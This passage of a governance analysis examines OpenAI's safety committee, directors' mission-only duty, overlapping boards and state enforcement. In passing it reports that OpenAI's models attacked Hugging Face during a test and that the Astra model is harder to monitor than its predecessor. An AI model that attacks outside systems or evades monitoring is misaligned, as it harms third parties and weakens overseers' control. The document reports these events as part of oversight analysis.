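If the committee demanded this four-week delay, OpenAI's directors couldn't lawfully resist on the ground that they owed it to their stockholders, as the directors of an ordinary company might. The expense of the delay also wouldn't lawfully justify telling management to stall or hiring lawyers to contest the committee's approval right. Paragraph 8 also makes it hard for the directors to reclassify the committee's demand as a commercial matter.

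Article III also says that directors and officers have no liability "whatsoever" for complying with the mission-only rule or for "facilitating compliance" with it. If the committee demanded that a launch be delayed, an investor who lost money as a result would therefore have great difficulty recovering it from the directors who accepted the demand or the executive who postponed the launch.

The provision also gives the foundation some protection. In Delaware, a controlling stockholder that blocks something the company wants to do can owe duties to the company and its other investors. A large investor might therefore claim that the foundation, acting through the committee, had abused its control by stopping a profitable model. Fried and Reiter think such a claim is unlikely to succeed, because the company's certificate defines its interests on safety issues as the mission.

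They intend this mainly as a warning to investors. In their view, so many AI projects raise safety issues that OpenAI's directors will often be free, or even obliged, to ignore profit. They worry that directors whom investors can't replace may hurt both the investors and the mission, as they think happened at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it let independent directors override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they wouldn't renew the license of the company's Israeli licensee. After a long and costly fight, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. (Fried was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

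Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's firing in 2023, after which he returned and several safety-minded researchers eventually left. These are useful warnings about dramatic gestures, but they are less relevant to a four-week delay, which doesn't require anyone to remove a chief executive or leave a market. Fried and Reiter also doubt that OpenAI's directors will repeat the events of 2023 soon, because competitors have caught up, so holding OpenAI back would do less good, and its engineers could take a blocked project elsewhere.

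### How a director could still argue for speed

Directors can also defend launching on schedule without mentioning profit. A director could argue that humanity is better off getting the model four weeks earlier, because medical researchers could start using it sooner and software companies could find their own security flaws before criminals do. The director could add that if OpenAI waits, a less careful developer might take the lead.

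A director could still count the $500 million under the mission-only rule, as a benefit to humanity instead of as revenue. If customers are willing to pay that much more for an earlier launch, they presumably expect to get at least that much value from it, and customers are part of humanity. The director could then weigh $500 million of benefits against $300 million of expected harm and vote to launch. One decent reply is that a delay would postpone most of the benefits by four weeks, while an attack on hospitals can't be undone. Another is that the mission is to benefit all of humanity, not just the people who can pay. But a director could sincerely disagree, and the mission-only rule doesn't settle the disagreement.

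The OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles that the company had to readopt, could help either side. Its principles include both long-term safety and technical leadership. Its most unusual commitment is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain infers from this that the mission could sometimes require OpenAI not to compete, which would undercut the argument that it always has to stay ahead. However, the company didn't put this commitment in its certificate, so it isn't legally binding the way Article III is.

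Courts are unlikely to decide which side is right. Under the *business judgment rule*, Delaware judges presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Judges who are reluctant to second-guess the price of a merger will probably be even more reluctant to decide whether releasing a new model in March or in April would be better for humanity.

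The duty also has limited reach inside the company, because Article III binds the board but employees make most safety decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) asks whether the Hugging Face incident shows the company failing to put the mission first. However, on-call staff advised on 27 June that the test didn't need to be stopped, and no public evidence shows that the question reached the directors. The directors should presumably make managers follow the same rule, since managers work under their authority, but the quoted text of Article III mentions officers only when it protects them from liability.

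Outside safety and security, directors follow the ordinary balancing rules. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the duty doesn't explicitly cover areas such as lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission. If OpenAI were deciding whether to oppose a costly safety law, its directors could argue that this was a political question rather than a safety question, and that they were therefore free to consider how much the law would cost the company.

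A harder case is a design choice that affects both cost and safety. Shortly before Astra's release, Not For Private Gain repeated a rumor that the model used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. In weighing such a tradeoff, the directors could count the extra intelligence as a benefit to humanity, but they couldn't count the savings to stockholders. OpenAI later acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It hasn't said publicly whether its directors discussed the tradeoff or why they accepted it.

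### The missing word "safely"

The argument for speed would be harder to make if the mission mentioned safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its 2024 tax filing, which became public in November 2025. The previous year's statement described AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The new one is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

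Ebrahim considers this a sign that OpenAI now prioritizes profit over safety. He also argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety, because neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions it.

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) collects the mission statement from every OpenAI tax filing since 2016. The word "safely" appears only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, but all the earlier ones refer to "safe AI technology". The filing for 2024 was therefore the first with no reference to safety.

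But a tax filing only describes a nonprofit's mission, while its certificate of incorporation defines its legal purpose. The nonprofit's 2020 certificate, which the host read out on 80,000 Hours, already stated its specific purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, without the word "safely". That word appeared in the next sentence, which said the nonprofit "may also" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology. The company's certificate has nearly the same two sentences. So OpenAI didn't remove "safely" from its legal mission in 2025. It may have weakened the wording earlier, since Fried and Reiter give the 2019 version of the mission as ensuring that "safe AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity".

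The other reply to Ebrahim is that the company's certificate expressly names safety and security in its mission-only provision. Ebrahim himself lists the mission-only duty among the conditions that might help keep people safe. The duty gives safety a legal status it wouldn't have in a standard public benefit corporation.

This reply is only partly convincing, because safety determines when the rule applies, not what the directors must aim for. The certificate defines the "Mission" as the first sentence alone. Once a safety issue comes up, the directors have to ask what would benefit all of humanity, which may not be the safest option. If the mission still required AGI to benefit humanity *safely*, the director who wanted to launch four weeks early would have a weaker case. Ebrahim therefore has a point, although the change in the tax filing makes it look bigger than it is.

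OpenAI also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from the same filing, and this may be the more important loss. The phrase described everything OpenAI did, while the directors' duty to consider only the mission preserves the idea only for safety and security.

### Who could sue

Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement only if they together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so a 2 percent stake would be worth about $17 billion. The foundation and Microsoft easily own enough, but a group of worried former employees probably wouldn't. After a listing on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million would be enough, so a small fund that cared about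 AI safety could bring a case.

It's unclear whether this minimum applies to the mission-only duty. A stockholder with fewer shares could argue that Article III replaces balancing on safety issues, so a suit over the duty isn't a suit to enforce the balancing requirement. If a court agreed, the directors would also lose the statute's special protection for balancing decisions and have to rely on the business judgment rule. The company would probably answer that Article III is itself the result of balancing, as its wording suggests.

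In November 2025, Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that there were no reported cases of stockholders suing on a public benefit corporation's behalf to enforce its mission. He thought such a suit was more likely to succeed against OpenAI's directors because the certificate is so explicit about what they may consider.

Suppose the company in the example is OpenAI, and it launches without the fix. A stockholder would have to prove that the launch raised a safety or security issue, which should be easy here, and that the directors considered something other than the mission. Proof that an attack followed or that most experts had favored waiting wouldn't be enough. The best evidence would be something like a slide that compared the cost of the delay with the likely cost of lawsuits, or an email from a director about missing the quarter's revenue target.

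Delaware law lets stockholders with a proper purpose inspect board minutes and some other formal records. But directors who know the rule have a strong reason not to mention revenue in those records, whatever they think. Not For Private Gain proposes that the attorneys general require records, made at the time of important decisions, showing that the committee considered only the mission. Similar records from the company's board would make the duty easier to enforce, though they would also make it easier for directors to learn what wording makes them appear to comply.

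Damages would be difficult to get. Fried and Reiter note that the certificate includes a standard clause that protects directors from paying damages for many kinds of mistakes. Delaware law doesn't let such a clause excuse bad faith, so the stockholder would probably have to prove that the directors knowingly broke the rule. Showing harm would also be a problem, because damages in a suit on the company's behalf go to the company, and if no attack happened, the early launch made the company $500 million.

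A court order to stop the launch would be more useful, but the stockholder would have to learn the directors' reasoning in time. Astra was released less than a month after the first public warning. Microsoft might know more than most stockholders, but it would have little financial reason to complain that a model came out too early.

The foundation is in the best position to sue. It owns enough stock to do so, the committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings, and the mission is the foundation's legal purpose. It also has quicker options than a lawsuit, since it can replace the company's directors or have the committee block a launch. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

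## Overlapping boards and the independence of the committee's members

Nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If the foundation had to decide whether to sue or replace the company's directors, these nine would be judging their own conduct.

The committee has the same problem on a smaller scale, because most of its members probably also sit on the company's board. They could have to decide whether to halt a launch that they had already discussed, and perhaps supported, as company directors.

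### The power to appoint and remove the company's directors

The foundation's board can use its Class N rights by voting at one of its own meetings, without other stockholders' support. OpenAI says these rights let it replace the company's directors "at any time".

Since the recapitalization, the foundation is publicly known to have used this power only to appoint members of the company's board, not to remove them. In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the New York bank BNY, joined both boards. OpenAI announced the appointments on 21 July, the day it disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connected their arrival with a possible stock market listing in 2027.

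The foundation's board would find it hard to remove company directors against the wishes of the dual directors. If it decides by simple majority, six of its eleven members have to agree. Kolter and Christiano, the only two who don't sit on the company's board, would need four dual directors to join them. Four might vote against a colleague after a scandal, but replacing the company's whole board would require at least four to vote to remove themselves.

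Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that if the dual directors turned out to be loyal mainly to the company, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless". It added that this power would then mainly strengthen those directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The foundation's control would still help keep investors from taking over the company, but it would do little to make the company follow the mission.

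Other critics doubt that the nonprofit has ever really controlled the business. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer said that the foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Weissman's claim is too strong, since the nonprofit's board did fire Altman in 2023. But that ended badly for most of the directors involved, so today's directors have reason to be careful about using that power.

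### How many directors sit on both boards

On the day the restructuring closed, the foundation had nine directors, eight of whom also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's list of directors at the time, as quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, still included the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The often-repeated count of seven dual directors out of eight applies only after he resigned in November 2025.

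| Date | Foundation directors | Dual directors | Nonprofit-only directors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing, 28 October 2025 | 9 | 8 (89%) | Kolter |
| After Summers resigned, November 2025 | 8 | 7 (88%) | Kolter |
| After Vélez and Vince joined, July 2026 | 10 | 9 (90%) | Kolter |
| After Christiano joined, 9 September 2026 | 11 | 9 (82%) | Kolter and Christiano |

The nine directors who sit on both boards are Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman, Vélez, Vince, the physician and former Gates Foundation chief executive Sue Desmond-Hellmann, and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. In November 2026, *OpenAI Report Card* still listed eleven foundation directors, including two who sat only on the foundation's board. OpenAI isn't known to have changed either board by early December.

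The share of dual directors has fallen slightly since the restructuring closed, but their number has risen from eight to nine. For nonprofit-only directors to have a majority, four of the nine would have to leave the company's board, or the foundation would have to add eight more directors who serve only on its board. Neither state required anything close to this. The foundation's board also chooses its own new members, so the dual directors hold most of the votes on who joins them.

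### Votes on the committee

The committee had four members when it became independent of management in 2024: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Public information about its current membership is incomplete. Inside Philanthropy, a news site about charitable giving, listed Nakasone as a member in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation named Kolter as the chair when it announced that Christiano was joining. OpenAI hasn't announced that D'Angelo or Seligman has left, so the committee probably has five members, three of them dual directors.

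Before September 2026, Kolter needed two dual directors to vote with him to get a majority of three out of four. A committee of five also needs three votes, but Kolter and Christiano now have two between them. Persuading one of D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman should be considerably easier than persuading two. This is probably the most important practical effect of Christiano's appointment, apart from his expertise.

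Kolter and Christiano, the two committee members who sit only on the nonprofit's board, can't decide anything on their own. If a launch needs the committee's approval, the three members who sit on both boards can approve it even if Kolter and Christiano object. If a launch goes ahead unless the committee halts it, the two need one more vote to halt it.

It would make a difference if D'Angelo or Seligman had quietly left. In a committee of four, Kolter and Christiano could force a 2–2 tie. A tie would block a launch that needed approval, but it wouldn't stop one that could proceed by default. If both had left, the nonprofit-only members would outnumber Nakasone and could act without him. (All of this assumes that the committee decides by a majority of its members, which is roughly the default under Delaware law when everyone attends. The foundation can set stricter rules.)

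Members can influence a committee like this in ways other than voting. Kolter testified that many delays came from requests for more information, and one persistent member can make many such requests. A chair normally also has a large say over the agenda and over when a review is finished.

The foundation's full board can change the committee's membership, and the memorandum restricts only who can be chair. The directors who sit on both boards could add two more of their own number to the committee without violating the memorandum. They have much less choice of chair, because only Kolter and Christiano currently qualify.

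### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano is a more unusual choice than the two bank executives. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and did early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers used to turn language models into assistants. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. The foundation appointed him on 9 September 2026, six days after OpenAI released Astra, so he had no vote on it.

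Christiano is unlikely to treat the committee's work as a formality. In his statement on joining, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, calling these figures rough expressions of his beliefs. He also wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary.

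A director with these beliefs has a strong reason to support a delay, and someone with his background is much harder to mislead about test results. But he said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and he was encouraged that the committee's other members took the issues seriously. He asked the public to judge OpenAI by behavior and results that outsiders can verify, which presumably include the committee's record.

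*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment may have been partly a public relations move, because it came during the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. That's possible, but there was also an October deadline, and OpenAI had good reasons to want this kind of expertise after that summer's events. OpenAI's motives for the appointment don't matter much for how Christiano will vote.

As an observer, he can follow the company board's discussions without taking on a company director's duties. Since the recapitalization, OpenAI had planned this role for its second nonprofit-only director.

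Christiano also works for the US government. When he joined the board, he was a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation noted that "as a Senior Technical Advisor" he would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. This almost certainly refers to his government job rather than his work for the committee, since a recusal that broad would make his committee seat nearly pointless. Federal conflict-of-interest law also generally bars government employees from working on matters that affect the finances of an organization they serve as a director.

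The recusals prevent Christiano from evaluating OpenAI's models for the government while he oversees the company, and from evaluating its competitors' models, where he might seem biased. They don't settle whether he should step aside at OpenAI if the committee reviews a deal with a federal agency, such as February's Pentagon contract, because his employer and the customer would be parts of the same government. If he did, the committee would lose one of its two nonprofit-only votes on a subject where it might need both.

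### Whether a new director satisfies paragraph 14

Paragraph 14 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gave OpenAI one year to reduce the overlap. By 28 October 2026, "at least one current [foundation] director (in addition to the [committee] Chair)" had to serve only on the foundation's board. Christiano joined seven weeks before the deadline, so whether he meets this requirement depends on what "current" means.

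It could mean a person who was already a director when OpenAI signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025, which would exclude Christiano. On this reading, one of the existing dual directors had to give up their seat on the company's board, and none of those still on the foundation's board has done so. OpenAI's description of its structure supports this reading fairly well. It says a second foundation director will "transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board", which someone who has only ever served there could not do. The same passage also uses "current" for the people who were directors at the time.

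Alternatively, "current" could mean anyone who is a foundation director when the deadline arrives, which Christiano clearly is. The drafters may have added the word to stop OpenAI from counting a former director or someone it had only promised to appoint. This reading makes the word nearly redundant, because anyone who serves on the foundation's board is a current director. Lawyers usually prefer a reading that gives every word a purpose, but contracts often contain words that add little.

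Delaware's version is easier to satisfy. The Delaware Department of Justice announced that within a year the foundation's board would have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who don't serve on the company's board. Its summary doesn't contain the word "current". Kolter and Christiano are two such directors, so OpenAI meets this condition as Delaware described it.

The purpose of paragraph 14 also favors counting Christiano. The states wanted a second person on the foundation's board who owes nothing to the company's stockholders, and he is one. A dual director who left the company's board to serve only on the foundation's would have brought experience of the company's board, but also a history of supporting its decisions. Even Not For Private Gain had asked in 2025 for a *new* nonprofit-only director with relevant expertise. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano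 met the requirement, though "just barely".

The one advantage of the strict reading is that it would have reduced the number of dual directors. OpenAI instead complied by enlarging the board. If one of the nine had also left the company's board, three of the eleven directors would now be nonprofit-only. That still wouldn't be close to a majority, so OpenAI's possible breach of the wording seems less important than how little paragraph 14 required.

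### Business ties of the directors

Directors can also have personal interests that conflict with the mission. Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that six of the ten foundation directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. *OpenAI Report Card* adds details from the evidence in *Musk v. Altman*.

| Director | Documented tie | How OpenAI's decisions could affect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
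| Altman | Investments in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy and Retro Biosciences | They could gain from OpenAI's spending or partnerships |
| Taylor | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models | Better models could improve its product |
| D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer, and a stockholder in the chipmaker Cerebras | Poe could gain from new models and Cerebras from OpenAI's spending on chips |
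| Ogunlesi | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund | The fund could gain from demand for computing |
| Vélez | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer | Probably little effect from any one release |
| Vince | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer | Probably little effect from any one release |

Altman's ties are the largest. *OpenAI Report Card* puts his personal stakes at more than $2 billion across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of this is in Helion, a fusion company that had been in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI. It also cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, when Altman and D'Angelo both owned Cerebras stock. It calls this a pattern of self-dealing. It also reports that a congressional committee is investigating and that ten state attorneys general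 have asked the US securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings.

Owning stock in a supplier doesn't prove that a director took part in the decision to buy from it, or that OpenAI paid too much. OpenAI needs enormous amounts of chips and power, and many of the people qualified to advise it have invested in the same industry. But it's reasonable to ask which directors recused themselves from these decisions.

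The ties matter less for safety decisions than the totals suggest. A four-week delay would hardly change a large bank's profits, and a bank has good reasons to want OpenAI's models to be secure. Taylor's position is more delicate, because Sierra's main product depends on models like OpenAI's and he chairs both boards. Of the committee's five probable members, Not For Private Gain lists such a tie only for D'Angelo. It lists none for Kolter, Nakasone or Seligman, and it predates Christiano's appointment.

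### Independence rules, conflict policies and training

Paragraph 15 of the memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Independent directors can't be employees or managers, and they can't have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Here too, the board decides whether its own members have such a relationship.

That decision could determine whether OpenAI complies. If the company's board consists of the nine dual directors, at least five have to be independent. Altman isn't, because he's the chief executive. Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman have no ties on Not For Private Gain's list, so OpenAI needs at least two of Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince to count as independent. The total ranges from three independent directors if the board counts none of those five to eight if it counts them all. Not For Private Gain rates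 OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" for this reason, but accepts that OpenAI would comply if only employees and managers fail the independence test.

For comparison, under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director isn't independent if they work for a business whose payments to or from the listed company exceed $1 million or 2 percent of that business's revenue in a year, whichever is greater. A bank with $20 billion in revenue could pay OpenAI $400 million a year without disqualifying its chief executive, but a startup with $100 million in revenue could pay only $2 million. Vélez and Vince would probably pass this test. It's less clear that Taylor would, because a company that builds its product on OpenAI's models could easily spend more than 2 percent of its revenue on them.

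Independence in paragraph 15 also mainly means independence from the company's managers, which is narrower than the independence the committee needs. A dual director can be fully independent in this sense and still owe duties to the company, have voted for its plans and want it to succeed.

Under paragraph 16, OpenAI must have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies. The company's board must also have separate committees, made up only of independent directors, for audit and risk, for pay, and for nominations and governance. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that these committees existed or who sat on them, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details of its conflict policy. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the policy requires directors to disclose their stakes and leave the room when the board discusses them, as a good policy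 would.

Paragraph 21 requires every dual director to attend annual training on the duties they owe to each board, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. It's a little odd for a company employee to teach directors when to put the company's interests aside, although the outside lawyers should help. Training can make directors aware of their two roles, but it can't do much about a director who doesn't want to overrule a decision they made the week before.

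### The case for and against shared directors

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not For Private Gain, considers the overlap a serious weakness in an otherwise improved deal. He told Obsolete that near-identical boards significantly undermine the foundation's power to hire and fire. In the November 2025 statement, he and his co-authors wrote that keeping the two roles apart would be difficult "for even the most informed and conscientious directors". *OpenAI Report Card* argues that it was never realistic to expect the same people to put the mission ahead of profit while seeking higher valuations for the company.

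OpenAI says the boards overlap to avoid "fragmented governance" and to help the mission and commercial success advance together. This reasoning has some merit, since two boards with no members in common could easily spend months arguing over what each was entitled to know. Directors who sit on both boards see the company's budgets and release schedules, and they can demand records that Kolter and Christiano, as observers, can't.

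This argument supports having some dual directors, but it doesn't explain why nine of eleven are needed. One or two on the committee could supply most of the same knowledge. The observers also receive many of the same papers, which reduces the advantage of having dual directors.

A better reply to the critics is that the mission-only duty applies to dual directors on both boards. When D'Angelo considers a dangerous launch as a company director, he has to ignore stockholders' returns, just as he does on the committee. This legal duty removes much of the conflict between his two roles in safety decisions. Hedley's objection is stronger for other decisions, such as how many of the company's researchers the foundation can borrow or what terms to accept in a stock market listing. In those decisions, the company's directors may weigh returns but the foundation's may not.

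The mission-only duty doesn't remove the problem of self-review. A director who sincerely concluded on one board that a launch would benefit humanity is unlikely to conclude the opposite on another, even if they have no interest in profit. The committee is supposed to provide a second opinion, but that opinion is less independent when most of its members helped form the original judgment.

Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the deal was better than he had expected. He argued that the foundation directors' fiduciary duty to the mission partly mitigates the overlap, because it gives the attorneys general a continuing way to enforce the mission. Markov is right that a dual director can't lawfully disregard the mission when voting on the foundation's board. But an attorney general would need evidence of why the directors voted as they did, and dual directors could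 attribute the same decision to either the company or the foundation. Markov's argument would be easier to assess if OpenAI answered Not For Private Gain's request to report how dual directors have handled actual conflicts and whether the foundation's board has its own lawyers.

The Delaware Supreme Court dealt with this kind of overlap in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two people who sat on both boards used UOP's information to work out that Signal could profitably pay up to $24 a share, but they didn't tell UOP's other directors, who accepted $21. The court held that a person who sits on two companies' boards owes full loyalty to both. It added that the result might have been entirely different if UOP had let an independent committee of its outside directors negotiate.

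The foundation could use the same remedy. If the company ignored a refusal by the safety committee, the foundation's board could let Kolter and Christiano alone decide whether to sue. Until September 2026, this would have meant a committee of one, which Delaware judges treat with particular suspicion. The dual directors would still have to vote to hand over the decision, but that asks much less of them than voting to sue or remove themselves.

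## What the states can enforce and how the committee's authority could change

If the foundation's directors won't act against the company or against each other, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can take them to court. Hardly anyone else can, because the foundation has no stockholders and its beneficiaries are all of humanity.

Delaware has authority over the nonprofit because OpenAI incorporated it there, and the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits. Under California's law on charitable trusts, the California Attorney General supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they incorporated elsewhere. OpenAI conceded in the memorandum that the foundation does both.

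In November 2025, Not For Private Gain argued that the recapitalization had narrowed the attorneys general's role, because they can now supervise only the powers that the foundation kept. They could sue, for example, if the foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission. But Not For Private Gain also argued that their role might expand, because they have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask about them.

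### Two sets of conditions

The two states coordinated their reviews, and their safety conditions are nearly the same. The paragraph numbers below are paired as in Not For Private Gain's September 2026 compliance review.

| Condition | California | Delaware | Differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety | ¶8 | ¶6 | Delaware's summary adds issues related to OpenAI's technology |
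| The committee stays in the foundation and has an approval right | ¶9 | ¶7 | California gets a copy of the contract, which Delaware's summary doesn't mention |
| The chair serves only on the foundation's board and observes the company's | ¶10 | ¶8 | None of substance |
| The committee can halt releases | ¶11 | ¶9 | California gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and Delaware of significant changes in corporate governance |
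| OpenAI reduces risks to teens and others | ¶12 | ¶10 | Delaware's summary leaves it out |
| The company gives the foundation staff and resources | ¶13 | ¶11 | In California's text, the foundation's board settles disputes |
| A second director serves only on the foundation's board | ¶14 | ¶12 | California's text refers to a "current" director |

Some of these differences may exist only because the Delaware Department of Justice published its list as a summary. But two conditions seem unique to California. OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in the state, and it acknowledged that the foundation's assets there benefit Californians.

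California's document is an agreement that both sides signed, while Delaware's is a statement that the attorney general issued after securing commitments from OpenAI. A breach claim is therefore more straightforward in California, and Delaware's attorney general might rely more on the foundation directors' fiduciary duties.

### What a state would have to prove

Neither document is a court order. OpenAI made representations about how it would run itself, and California relied on them in agreeing not to object. Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general made their non-objection depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

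The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI therefore can't end it alone, but the committee could still lose the memorandum's protection if the state's position changed. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, and a future California attorney general could agree to end the memorandum without a judge's approval.

How hard a case would be to win depends a lot on what went wrong. If the committee refused to clear a model and the company launched it anyway, California would have a fairly simple case. It would have to prove the refusal and the launch, which together would be strong evidence that the approval right wasn't "effective". The state would bring the claim against the foundation, because the company isn't a party to the memorandum, and would ask the court to order the foundation to enforce its contract or use its power over the company's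 directors.

A state would find it much harder to act against a committee that cleared a dangerous model because its members didn't want to cost the company money. This wouldn't obviously breach the memorandum, which guarantees the committee's power to halt releases but doesn't require it to halt any particular one. The state would have to prove that the members breached their duties to the foundation and the mission. Under the business judgment rule, a bad decision alone wouldn't prove a breach, and evidence of the members' motives would be as hard to find as in a stockholder's suit against the company's directors.

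California could also claim that OpenAI misled it during the review. Its decision not to object depends on OpenAI having given it accurate information and left out no material facts. But the recapitalization would be very hard to undo now, because investors put in another $122 billion in March 2026, and most of them had nothing to do with what OpenAI told the state. A judge would probably prefer to order OpenAI to make its representations true.

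The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and the state wouldn't have lost any money it could claim as damages. So the state would mainly seek court orders to restore a power the committee had lost, hand over a document, or stop a transaction. In a suit over fiduciary duties, it could also ask the court to make directors repay losses or, in an extreme case, to remove those directors.

A court-supervised decree would have been stronger. A judge turns the terms of such a settlement into an order and usually keeps authority over the case. If the defendant breaks the terms, the government can ask the same judge for a finding of contempt, which can lead to fines. Decrees often also provide for an independent monitor, and the parties can't change them without the judge's approval. Under the memorandum, California would first have to file a new lawsuit, prove a breach and win an order, and it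 could seek a contempt finding only if OpenAI then violated that order.

The extra step matters most for releases, because they can happen within weeks, as Astra's did. A judge can issue a temporary order within days, but the state has to know something is wrong. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the attorney general that the committee has refused a model or that the company has ignored a refusal.

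### Meetings, experts and public reports

The states are supposed to learn about problems mainly through meetings. Senior people from the company must be available to California's attorney general every quarter, and more often if needed, and members of the foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI has to help set the agenda and provide "timely information about its operations". Delaware has similar terms. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) reported that the two offices would monitor the company together every quarter.

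Strangely, the memorandum doesn't require anyone from the Safety and Security Committee to attend the quarterly meetings. Those who must attend are company employees, whom the committee is supposed to oversee. The state can presumably ask to see Kolter, and OpenAI would look bad if it refused. Nothing about the timing or content of the meetings is public.

Delaware's attorney general, Jennings, told Delaware Public Media that one of the independent directors would be a safety expert. Christiano fits that description well. Jennings expected this director to report any issues immediately, but neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's summary requires a safety expert or obliges a director to report to the state. Directors also normally have to keep a board's business confidential.

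California can hire experts at the foundation's expense, but only to review the few transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. That should help an office that doesn't employ many AI researchers. If the state wanted a specialist to check whether the committee had been right to clear Astra, it would have to pay for one itself.

The public is supposed to get its information from the company's mission report. Delaware law normally requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public benefit only to its stockholders, and only every two years. Paragraph 17 requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates the company's progress toward the mission. The report doesn't have to mention the committee, so OpenAI could comply by covering only topics such as medical research and tutoring.

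OpenAI had not published a report by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, which expected the first one soon. It's unclear whether one has come out since. OpenAI might argue that "at least annually" allows it to report a few months after the year ends, as companies do with their accounts. That reading would be reasonable, but a report published after a stock market listing would be much less useful to people deciding whether to buy the shares.

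### Five ways to reduce the committee's power

Neither state has a right to approve or veto a change to the committee's authority. They get some form of notice, and if they object, they can sue.

| Change | Who decides | What California gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New resolution on the committee's authority | The foundation's board | Advance notice of a material change, with no set number of days |
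| Amendment to the contract on the approval right | The foundation and the company | A prompt copy of a material amendment, and advance notice if it materially changes the committee's authority |
| Amendment to the company's certificate | The company's board and stockholders, with the foundation's written approval for the changes that matter most here | 21 days' notice of changes to the mission or material cuts to the Class N rights |
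| Surrender of the Class N shares | The foundation's board | Probably 21 days' notice, as a change of control |
| Stock market listing | The company | No notice of the listing itself |

Delaware gets 21 days' notice of mostly the same events. It also has a right to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. That right is vaguer but potentially broader, and could apply to any row of the table.

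The 21 days begin only once California has all the material facts, and an incomplete notice doesn't count as filed. Three weeks is not long to analyze a complicated transaction, but it should be enough to ask a court for a temporary order. Advance notice without a set number of days is much weaker, since OpenAI could arguably give it the evening before.

**A new resolution** would be the simplest way to weaken the committee. The foundation's board can normally replace its own resolutions, including the 2024 consent that sets the committee's remit, and the dual directors probably have enough votes to do it alone.

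Notice wouldn't necessarily make such a change lawful. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the committee "will have" the authorities in the 2024 consent and "will continue to have" the power to halt releases. A resolution that removed either would breach the memorandum even if OpenAI gave a month's warning. OpenAI could argue that a right to notice is pointless if the committee's authority can never change, but under this reading the notice rule would still apply when the board expanded that authority or changed details that the memorandum doesn't fix.

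The board could also weaken the committee without changing its authority, by appointing more compliant members or giving it no staff. California's notice rule doesn't clearly cover either step.

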